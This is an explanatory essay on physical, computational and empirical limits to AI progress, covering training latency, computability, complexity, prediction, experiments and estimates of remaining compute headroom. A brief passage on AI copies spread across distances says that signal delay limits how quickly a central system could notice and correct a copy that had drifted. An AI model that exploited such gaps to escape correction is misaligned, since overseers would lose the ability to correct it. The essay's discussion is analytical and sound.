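The parts of a large machine can stay fast if they are organised as a hierarchy. Small groups work quickly on their own, larger groups exchange results less often, and the top level coordinates everything slowly. Sandberg compares this to the brain, where fast lower-level systems handle most perception and movement and slower systems step in when necessary. He thinks a much larger mind could stay unified in the same way, because the top level would rarely need to deal with details.

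Sandberg's most detailed example is a diamond computer called Zeus, with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and a switching time of a trillionth of a second. At that speed, only units about 0.3 millimetres across could keep all their parts in step, and a signal between distant units would take about 40 billion steps. Wiring would fill most of the machine. Sandberg gives each unit about 100 links, and although only one in a hundred is long, the long links would take up about 2,200 times as much space as the units. The units would form a layer 1.35 kilometres deep around the wiring.

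The drawbacks of splitting a mind into parts depend on the task. Testing a million separate designs needs little communication between parts, so a planet-sized machine could do it well. A long proof in which each step depends on the one before might go faster on a machine a few centimetres wide. Beyond a certain size, extra hardware lets a mind think about more things at once but doesn't help it finish a single chain of thought sooner.

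### One command over distant copies

An AI with many copies spread over the Earth would face the same delays. A central system could send a question by fibre to the far side and get an answer in about 0.2 seconds. That is fast enough to direct nearly anything that happens at human speed, but too slow for decisions a copy must make within milliseconds.

A signal would take 33 minutes to cross the diameter of the Earth's orbit and return, and a single chip could perform 10^19 operations in that time. A central command could still set goals and divide up resources, but its orders would be based on old information. Distant copies of the AI would have to handle anything urgent themselves, under rules they had received in advance.

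Copies of the same program have an advantage over human subordinates because, given the same information, they can reach the same decision without exchanging messages. But copies in different places observe different things and may learn different lessons. They can share what they learn, but those updates are also delayed. Delay limits how quickly a central system could notice and correct a copy that had changed, though it does not by itself give copies conflicting goals.

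Sandberg argues that a civilisation with very fast software minds could deal with the outside world at a comfortable pace even if its individual members could not, because a hierarchy can include levels of any speed. This is a reply to the argument that such minds would lose interest in the outside world because everything there would seem almost frozen.

### Communication delay in training runs

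Training already requires many chips to work together. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next step cannot start until the adjustment is complete, and within a step the model's layers must run in order.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest run that could finish in three months with the NVIDIA H100 and similar chips. The limit set by delay follows from four steps:

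1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 consecutive matrix multiplications per training step.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips, so a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months therefore leave time for about 2.2 billion training steps.
4. If each step processes 4 million tokens (short pieces of text) and the model needs 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 4 × 10^14 parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 operations to train.

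Adding chips would not raise this limit. Bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data, would become a constraint much earlier. In the simulations, chips spent much more of their time waiting once a run exceeded about 2 × 10^28 operations. That was about 100 times the size of the largest run at the time, and at the recent rate of growth, runs would have reached that size in about three years. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

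The limits depend heavily on batch size, because larger batches mean fewer steps. But beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves each adjustment to the model. The baseline estimate assumes that this maximum useful batch size grows with the sixth root of the computing in a run. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it grew roughly with the cube root, which would let runs reach about 3 × 10^33 operations before efficiency fell. A tenfold cut in delays and much faster links between all the chips would help less, raising the largest efficient run to about 5 × 10^31 operations. Developers could run out of money first, since even 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

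The same arithmetic gives an example of a minimum generation time. Large models now train on about 10^13 tokens, which is 2.5 million steps at 4 million tokens each. At 3.6 milliseconds or more per step, the run would take at least about two and a half hours, however many chips the developer had. Cutting a three-month run to two and a half hours would take at least 900 times as many chips. Better algorithms and shorter delays could lower the minimum.

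Most of the delay in these calculations comes from chips and network equipment rather than the speed of light. Distance matters when developers spread a training run over several sites, usually because no single site has enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says companies trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, at distances they have not disclosed. According to *Multicluster training*, Google put a complete copy of a Gemini model on each group of 4,096 chips. Each copy processes different data, and the copies then combine their adjustments.

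This method suits long distances because the sites need to communicate only once per batch. At 2.5 million steps in three months, each step lasts about 3 seconds. A signal takes about 48 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre and back, which is less than 2 percent of a step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by a fibre network of that length, is technically feasible.

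Shorter training steps leave less computation to overlap with the communication delay. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fibre manufacturer Corning, simulates training models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters across two data centres up to 1,000 kilometres apart. According to the paper, delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle for a significant part of the time. NVIDIA also lists delay as an obstacle and says it is often 20 milliseconds or more between regions.

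On the ordinary internet, bandwidth is a greater obstacle than delay. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with the simplest method and home upload speeds would take 5,000 years. Companies have trained much smaller models over the internet by greatly reducing the data that sites exchange.

Over interplanetary distances, signal delay would again take up most of the run time. If two sites on opposite sides of the Earth's orbit had to exchange a message and a reply after each of 2.5 million steps, the run would take about 160 years. Each site could take many steps between exchanges, but the copies of the model would diverge.

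### Why exponential growth must end

The speed of light also limits how quickly a system can gather resources, and it turns Ord's remark about cubic growth beyond the solar system into a firm bound. By time t, a system that starts in one place can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct, so if matter has an average density ρ, the mass available is at most

M = (4/3)πρc³t³.

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast each kilogram of matter can compute, so in the long run total computing power also can't grow faster than the cube of time. Better designs can make it grow faster only until they reach that bound.

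Any exponential eventually overtakes a cubic curve. In the next table, both quantities equal 1 after the first year.

| Years elapsed | Growth with the cube of time | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 524,288 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^29 |

A system that had used everything within a light-year by the end of its first year could therefore keep doubling its resources annually for less than 12 years. If its resources doubled only once a century, it could continue for about 3,500 years. Under cubic growth, resources double each time the elapsed time increases by 26 percent. After a century, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a millennium it takes 260.

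A real system would fall well short of this bound. Expansion at 1 percent of the speed of light would reach only a millionth of the volume in the same time. Matter is also unevenly spread, with almost all the mass of the solar system in the Sun and the next star more than four light-years away, so a system that had used up everything nearby would have to wait years for its next large gain. If results also had to return to the starting point by a given date, the system could use only resources within half the distance, or an eighth of the volume.

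Sandberg discusses wormholes, shortcuts through space that would avoid these delays, but nobody knows whether they can exist. He also notes that the universe may keep expanding at an accelerating rate. Light leaving Earth today would then never reach the most distant galaxies, so the matter within reach would be finite and even cubic growth would end.

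## Which problems stay hard for any intelligence?

Even a computer that had reached every physical limit would fail at some tasks. For some problems, no program can find the answer, however long it runs. For others, a suitable program exists but would need more computing power than anyone could ever build. Some answers depend on facts that the available data do not contain. More computing power helps only when the obstacle is the amount of computation required, and often only a little.

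### What no program can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem, and the proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program H always answers the question correctly.
2. Write a program D that takes the code of any program, asks H whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input, and then does the opposite.
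3. Run D on its own code. If H predicts that D will finish, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D finishes.
4. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The proof assumes nothing about how capable H is, so it applies to any reasoner whose thinking a computer could carry out. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used this as one of six arguments against runaway growth in intelligence, since no improvement in performance can make an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligent machine would not need to solve such problems, because plenty of solvable ones exist at every level of difficulty.

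The theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether any given program will end, but this is easy to tell for many individual programs. For example, a loop that counts down from ten always ends, and a programmer can make any program end by giving it a time limit.

Yampolskiy's earlier paper *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* lists related theorems that might obstruct self-improvement. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so no general test can recognise a very intelligent program. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. An AI that reasoned within such a system could not prove that a successor with the same rules would reach only true conclusions.

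Neither theorem prevents ordinary progress. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and as Yampolskiy notes, designers who build a program for a purpose can avoid the problem. AI developers try a new system on test problems and keep it if it scores higher, without proving that it is better. Löb's theorem is a greater difficulty for anyone who wants a guarantee that a self-modifying AI will keep its original goals, because tests cannot cover every situation.

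Yampolskiy also reports an argument by Matthew Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If a self-improving program rewrites itself n times to produce version n, then the first version and the number n are enough to describe version n fully. After a million rewrites, that number adds only about 20 bits to the description, which suggests that the program has learned almost nothing.

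But algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of usefulness. A perfect strategy for chess has low algorithmic complexity, because a short program could compute it from the rules given enough time, yet nobody has found it. Mahoney also assumes that the program gets no outside input, whereas developers give their systems new data in every round.

### The best possible reasoner

Computer scientists have a precise description of an ideal agent, called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised. It works in three steps:

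1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world. It gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves that weight.
2. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments that are still possible. The calculation includes the value of anything the action would teach it.

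Hutter and Shane Legg turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence,

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

The sum covers all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. AIXI achieves the highest possible score on this weighted average, though a specialist may beat it in a particular environment.

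Nobody can build AIXI, because weighing every hypothesis exactly would require knowing which programs keep producing output and which get stuck, and that would require solving the halting problem. Real programs can approximate AIXI and get closer with more computing, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. AIXI also reasons as if it stood outside the world, so the original theory does not cover a machine that can alter its own hardware.

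AIXI is still useful as an upper bound, because even an ideal reasoner needs evidence. To open a lock with a random four-digit code, it would need about 5,000 attempts on average, the same as a child who tries the codes in order. AIXI would be better at looking for clues, such as worn buttons, but if there are none, its intelligence gives it no advantage.

Genewein and colleagues use limits like these to argue that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds.

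| Source of the limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | Speed of signals, speed of computing, memory and energy efficiency |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, such as many on organisms or societies |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible, and how fast anyone can build them |
| Ignorance and limited control | Predictions that depend on incomplete or imprecise measurements |
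| Computational complexity | Problems that need too many steps |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer or no formal system can settle |

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

### Problems that cost too much

A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n possible answers. A delivery company that must decide which of 40 parcels to put on a lorry has about 1.1 trillion options, and each extra parcel doubles that number. A computer a trillion times as fast could therefore search all the options for only about 40 more parcels in the same time.

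The effect of more computing depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

| Steps needed for size n | With a thousand times the computing | With a trillion times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10 times the size | 10,000 times the size |
| 2^(n/2) | 20 more choices | 80 more choices |
| 2^n | 10 more choices | 40 more choices |

The top row is typical of problems with an efficient method, such as solving n linear equations. The middle row shows roughly what a quantum computer could do with Grover's algorithm, the fastest possible quantum method for a search without helpful structure. Quantum computers only double the number of extra choices here, although Yampolskiy suggests that they would avoid most limits of this kind. Even closing the 10^32-fold gap between a current chip and Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer would add only about 106 choices to a brute-force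 search.

Whether better methods exist for such problems is an open question in computer science, known as P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP, and that nobody had publicly settled the question by 28 November 2026. They add that a proof of P = NP might not lead to a method fast enough to use.

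A better algorithm can help a great deal with the hardest of these problems even if it doesn't run in polynomial time. Replacing a method that takes 2^n steps with one that takes 1.31^n lets the same computer handle about 2.6 times as many choices in the same time. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far in arguing that, if P does not equal NP, progress on these problems will come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence.

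Complexity theory also usually describes the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often need far less computing than those bounds suggest. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem. The best methods guaranteed to work for any set of n cities take about 2^n steps, which puts even a few hundred cities out of reach. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that no shorter one existed. Their program could rule out vast numbers of routes without examining each one. Finding a route within 1 percent of the shortest is easier still.

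To win a contest, a player only needs to be better than the opponent. Chess programs beat every human, though they are not close to solving chess. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess, and that the large gains came from smarter search, for example estimating which positions were worth examining.

Complexity is a stronger barrier when someone can choose the problem. In a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Defenders can cancel a trillion-fold increase in the attacker's computing power by adding 40 bits. This defense fails if the attacker finds a shortcut, and nobody has proved that today's ciphers have none. Basu and Sabin report that AI is not publicly known to have broken any widely used modern encryption.

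### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems appeared to overturn one of the main assumptions about which problems are hard. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

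Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes this as having to try nearly every possible answer, but that is closer to a stronger version of the hypothesis. The original allows algorithms much faster than brute force, and researchers have found some that take about 1.31^n steps, which corresponds to c = 0.39.

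On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published its own proof the same day. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The O stands for an unknown constant factor. Because √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n and falls below cn for every fixed c.

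It falls extremely slowly. The next table assumes that the unknown constant is 1 and that the logarithms are to base 2.

| Number of variables n | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| One thousand | 1.05 |
| One trillion | 0.84 |
| 10^100 | 0.46 |
| 10^10,000 | 0.08 |

Brute force has a fraction of 1. On these assumptions, the new bound does not beat the older algorithms until a formula has about 10^168 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. That figure comes from a small news site, but the formula also suggests that the threshold would be extremely large.

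The proofs are probably correct, but independent reviewers had not finished checking them by early November. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* says that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it a day later in Lean, a computer language that verifies each logical step. Two other researchers soon posted simpler versions. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to help organise the review but stressed that their involvement did not certify the proofs. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that the verdict was still to come. The November version of the report by Genewein and colleagues calls the results "candidate refutations".

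The refutation would not make other hard problems easy. Fortnow explains that it does not help find the shortest route through n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. But it shows that a limit hundreds of studies relied on was only a conjecture.

Other results from November would make some limits firmer. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs would show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can efficiently calculate the permanent, a sum of products of the numbers in a matrix. Automated checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. Scott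 Aaronson, a prominent complexity theorist, wrote that week that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

OpenAI also claimed to have found the exact limit for multiplying large matrices, the core operation in neural networks. According to Root.cz, the number of steps for two n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, and no method can achieve a lower exponent. Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the school method and by about 4.8 at the claimed limit. If the proof is right, better algorithms can speed up this operation only so far. But the exponent describes very large matrices, and the method may be no faster at the sizes AI systems use.

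### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Some predictions fail because small errors in the data grow. In a simple chaotic system, an initial measurement error δ grows exponentially at a rate λ. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum Δ, which happens after a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

The length of a reliable forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so huge gains in precision extend it only slightly. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise add about ten days, and measurements a trillion times as precise add about 40. A cleverer forecaster can use the data better but cannot recover digits that nobody measured.

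The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather may be even less predictable. The atmosphere contains swirls of every size, and errors grow faster in small swirls and spread to larger ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide turns over in about 63 percent of the time. If each halving of the smallest measured scale adds 63 percent as much forecast time as the halving before, infinitely many halvings add only about 2.7 times as much forecast time as the first one. The total is finite for the same reason Solomonoff's shrinking doublings fit into a finite period.

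Even a perfect forecaster might be unable to predict the weather beyond a fixed time, however many instruments observed the air. In Lorenz's model, this limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The result depends on how much energy small swirls of air contain, and nobody has proved that it holds for the full equations of the atmosphere.

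An agent that can't predict specific events far ahead can often still predict averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town a year from today, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. The agent can also adjust its plans as events unfold. How much this would help in a conflict depends on how quickly the agent can observe and respond.

### Does prediction resist self-improvement?

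Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) bases a general objection to an intelligence explosion on the limits of prediction. He argued that an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful only if it could rapidly improve its predictions by modifying itself. He modelled the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, whose predictions depend on its starting assumptions, its data and its calculations. Rewriting its own code can bring its calculations closer to the ideal answer for the data it has, but cannot improve on that answer or supply new data. Benthall concluded that governments should worry less about self-improvement and more about who can collect and store data.

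The model is a sound account of the upper bound, and AIXI is subject to the same restriction. But knowing that a bound is far above human ability isn't enough to work out the size of the gap between them.

Protein folding shows how much people can fail to extract from data they already have. For decades, biologists had published the shapes of proteins in a public database. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from that database to predict the shapes of other proteins far more accurately than earlier methods had. The improvement came mostly from a better algorithm. But no algorithm could predict a random lock code from existing data, because the data contain no information about it. Supporting Benthall's argument would require evidence that most important predictions are like guessing that code.

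An AI with access to the world can also gather data, for example by buying records, installing sensors or running experiments, and better reasoning would help it choose the most informative data to collect. This is consistent with Benthall's emphasis on access to data, but weakens his claim that self-improvement is of little concern.

### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no higher kind of intelligence for a machine to reach. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. A machine might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to overcome both disadvantages.

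A related argument starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules with pencil and paper can compute the same functions as a general-purpose computer. Yampolskiy points out that the thesis assumes unlimited time and paper. At one operation per second, a person would need about 160 million years to repeat what one of Microsoft's Maia 200 chips does in a second, so the two have very different abilities in practice even though they can compute the same functions.

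Using a computer makes up for only some of this. A human who relies on a machine must still read its results and decide what to do next, which an AI can also do at machine speed. Memory also affects which ideas a mind can form, since noticing a connection between two facts usually requires having both in mind. AI systems can already take in several books within seconds.

Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could meet that standard by thinking as humans do, but faster and with better organisation. It would not need ideas beyond human understanding, so this kind of superintelligence is compatible with Deutsch's view, which may be right, that people could eventually understand every idea a machine had.

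### How far can intelligence replace experiments?

New technology requires facts as well as ideas, and someone usually has to find those facts by experiment. Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but only up to a point.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds has a useful effect, that a laboratory can test mixtures of them, and that each test takes three months. If the laboratory tests the compounds one at a time, it needs about 500 tests on average, or more than 120 years. If it tests half of the remaining candidates together each time, it needs ten tests, or two and a half years. It can even run all ten tests at once and finish in three months if it gives each compound a different ten-digit binary number and makes one mixture for each digit, containing the compounds that have a 1 there.

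No planner can guarantee success with fewer than ten tests, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possibilities. A planner also can't finish in less than three months without a faster test or a way to calculate the answer. Many real experiments are harder, because mixtures interfere with one another or each result determines what to test next.

Calculation can replace an experiment when scientists already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived an equation for the motion of rockets and showed that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. Engineers still had to build engines and learn from their failures, and no rocket reached space until 1944.

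The essay's main complaint is that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become and neglected how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-developing population of superhuman AI agents to invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft close to the speed of light within a year or two. Such a forecast assumes that a shortage of capable workers is the main thing holding these inventions back. Epoch AI proposes a way to test the assumption:

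1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials.
2. State what the AI workers can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The only public example that Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. That estimate concerns construction speed and relies on robots that do not yet exist. It does not show how quickly AI could solve a problem whose basic science is unknown.

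One objection to such studies is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch AI replies that a study can start with a less capable system. If a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level workers would fail, the study would at least identify the obstacle that cleverer ones would have to overcome. Another objection is that engineering forecasts have a poor record. Epoch AI cites successful forecasts such as Tsiolkovsky's, but admits that it selected them and that the record might look worse if all the failures were visible.

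The essay does not estimate how many experiments greater intelligence could replace, and the number must differ from one technology to another. Chips need more physical tests than software, and developing a treatment to extend human life by 20 years would be even harder to speed up. An AI might find early chemical signs that the treatment works, but researchers would have to observe people for many years to confirm that those signs predict longer lives.

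## How far is today's AI from the physical limits?

In early 2025 Forethought estimated how many orders of magnitude each of the three feedback loops could still add to effective compute before reaching physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought called the result a rough research note and said it was less confident in the methods and conclusions.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
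|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using the energy of the whole sun | 9 more | 32 |

The note itself gave 13 for software, so each of its totals was one higher. Forethought later lowered the top of the range used for that figure, which moved the midpoint to 12.

The table's rows differ greatly in reliability. Astronomers know the sun's output very precisely, but nobody has measured how good software could become, so the software figure, the largest in the table, is also the least certain.

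### Where the twelve orders for software come from

Forethought measures software by its training efficiency, meaning how capable a system becomes for a given amount of training compute. Its estimate is the sum of two gaps, one between the first human-level AI and the human brain, and one between the brain and the best possible learner.

To estimate the gap between AI and the brain, the researchers compared how many operations each needs to learn. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 operations. They supposed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, each as useful as one in a brain. They based the training figure on the assumption that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-6 would then be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner.

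Forethought estimated the gap between the brain and the best possible learner by listing seven ways software could improve on the brain and guessing the size of each improvement.

| Possible advantage over the brain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
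| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses together gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so it lowered the top of the range to 10. The midpoint between 4 and 10 is 7, and adding the five orders of magnitude between AI and the brain gives 12.

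The widest range in the table comes from applying a rule for language models to the brain. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, its nearest equivalent to parameters, and Forethought counts one piece of data per second of life, or 10^9 in 30 years. By the language-model rule, the brain has far too little experience for its size, and a smaller network with more data could match it with much less computation. But a second of vision contains far more information than a word of text, and nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. This uncertainty accounts for four of the ten orders of magnitude between the low and high totals.

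The 12 orders of magnitude describe how much more a lab could get out of a fixed amount of training. They do not mean that a lab could train a human-level system with a trillionth of the computing. Forethought expects much smaller reductions in the computing needed, because no method could train such a system with what GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

### What if human-level AI needs less training?

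The result depends directly on the assumption that training the first human-level system takes 10^29 operations. If it takes fewer, the system's software is already closer to the ceiling and has less room to improve.

| Operations to train the first human-level system | Orders of magnitude behind human learning | Midpoint of software headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 5 | 12 |
| 10^28 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 9.7 |

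Forethought's later paper uses 10^28 and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way, which gives a full range of 6 to 16. The bottom row is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers have not published the training compute of the leading 2026 models, so outsiders cannot tell how far it exceeds Grok 4's. If systems trained at roughly Grok 4's scale could replace human researchers, the software headroom would be about 200 times smaller than in Forethought's original calculation.

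Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed has a similar effect. Some estimates Sharma cites put it at 10^17 operations per second, a hundred times Forethought's figure. A lifetime of learning would then take 10^26 operations, and every midpoint in the table would fall by two orders of magnitude. The lowest would be 7.7, still a factor of 50 million.

The calculation also starts from the first AI that can do all the research. Less capable systems will have sped up research before then and made some of the easier improvements, so by the time that AI arrives, software may already be closer to the ceiling than it is today.

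### The energy of the Earth and the sun

The six orders of magnitude for chip technology are the gap between current chips and Landauer's limit. CMOS can achieve only about two of them, while reversible computing might allow more than six.

For chip production, Forethought asked how much energy AI chips could eventually use. It reasoned in three steps:

1. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of them. AI's share was therefore 0.1 to 0.3 percent and could perhaps grow 100-fold.
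2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together with the larger share, this makes 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five.
3. Solar power in space could increase the total another billionfold, or nine orders of magnitude.

AI's share of electricity has grown since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, projects that AI-focused centres will triple their consumption over the same period and conventional ones will increase theirs by 40 percent. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the total.

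All data centres used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity that year, according to the IEA, so AI's share was about 0.5 percent. A 100-fold increase would now take half of the world's electricity. If AI's share stopped at 30 percent, the top of Forethought's range, it could grow about 60-fold, and the energy headroom on Earth would fall only from 5.5 to 5.2 orders of magnitude.

The next table compares AI's consumption with the energy available.

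| Energy flow | Watts | Multiple of AI's use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^10 | 1 |
| The world's electricity, 2025 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 190 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 9 million |
| The sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^16 |

If AI's power use grew by five orders of magnitude, it would reach about 2 × 10^15 watts, roughly 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sunlight at the surface averages about 180 watts per square metre. To supply that much power, solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover some 54 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land.

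Growth by 14 orders of magnitude, Forethought's figure for expansion that includes space, would take about half a percent of the sun's output. That is a cautious estimate of the physical limit, since capturing all of the sun's output would add another two orders of magnitude. The figure is little help in predicting when anyone could build the collectors.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the headroom would last 12 years for software alone, 18 years for software and chip technology together, and 23 years for all three loops with Earth's energy, or 32 years with the sun's.

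Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings. If software improvements doubled effective compute every day, that room for growth would last about 40 days. With one doubling a month, as in the earlier example of a minimum generation time, it would last about three years and four months. Chip production could hardly double daily, because it needs new factories.

The headroom can also be measured in generations of AI. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out almost three years apart, so at tenfold growth a year the step between them was nearly three orders of magnitude. Software alone has room for about four more steps of that size. Software and chip technology together allow six or seven, and all three loops allow about eight with Earth's energy and nearly 12 with the sun's.

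This conversion works only if each further tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI as much as earlier ones did. Forethought assumes this but warns that the assumption may be too optimistic, because labs may have to use a lot of compute to make good training data, which for earlier models came from the internet. The assumption may also be too pessimistic if someone finds a type of network that gains more from extra compute than today's networks do.

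How much extra computing helps also depends on the task. Four steps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could transform scientific research and still leave some of the problems scientists care about almost as hard as before, because those problems require brute-force search, where extra computing adds little.

### Objections to the estimate

The software figure drew the most criticism. When Forethought presented it on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the paper's formal model looked more rigorous than its inputs justified. Known physical limits such as Landauer's do little to establish whether better learning algorithms would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, which is the paper's estimate, or 300 or three million times.

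Davidson conceded much of this. He had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He described the guess for learning algorithms as "especially ungrounded", because it covered every improvement not listed elsewhere, and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations. But he maintained that the exercise provided some evidence. For instance, the interviews turned up several large advantages over the brain, when they might have turned up none.

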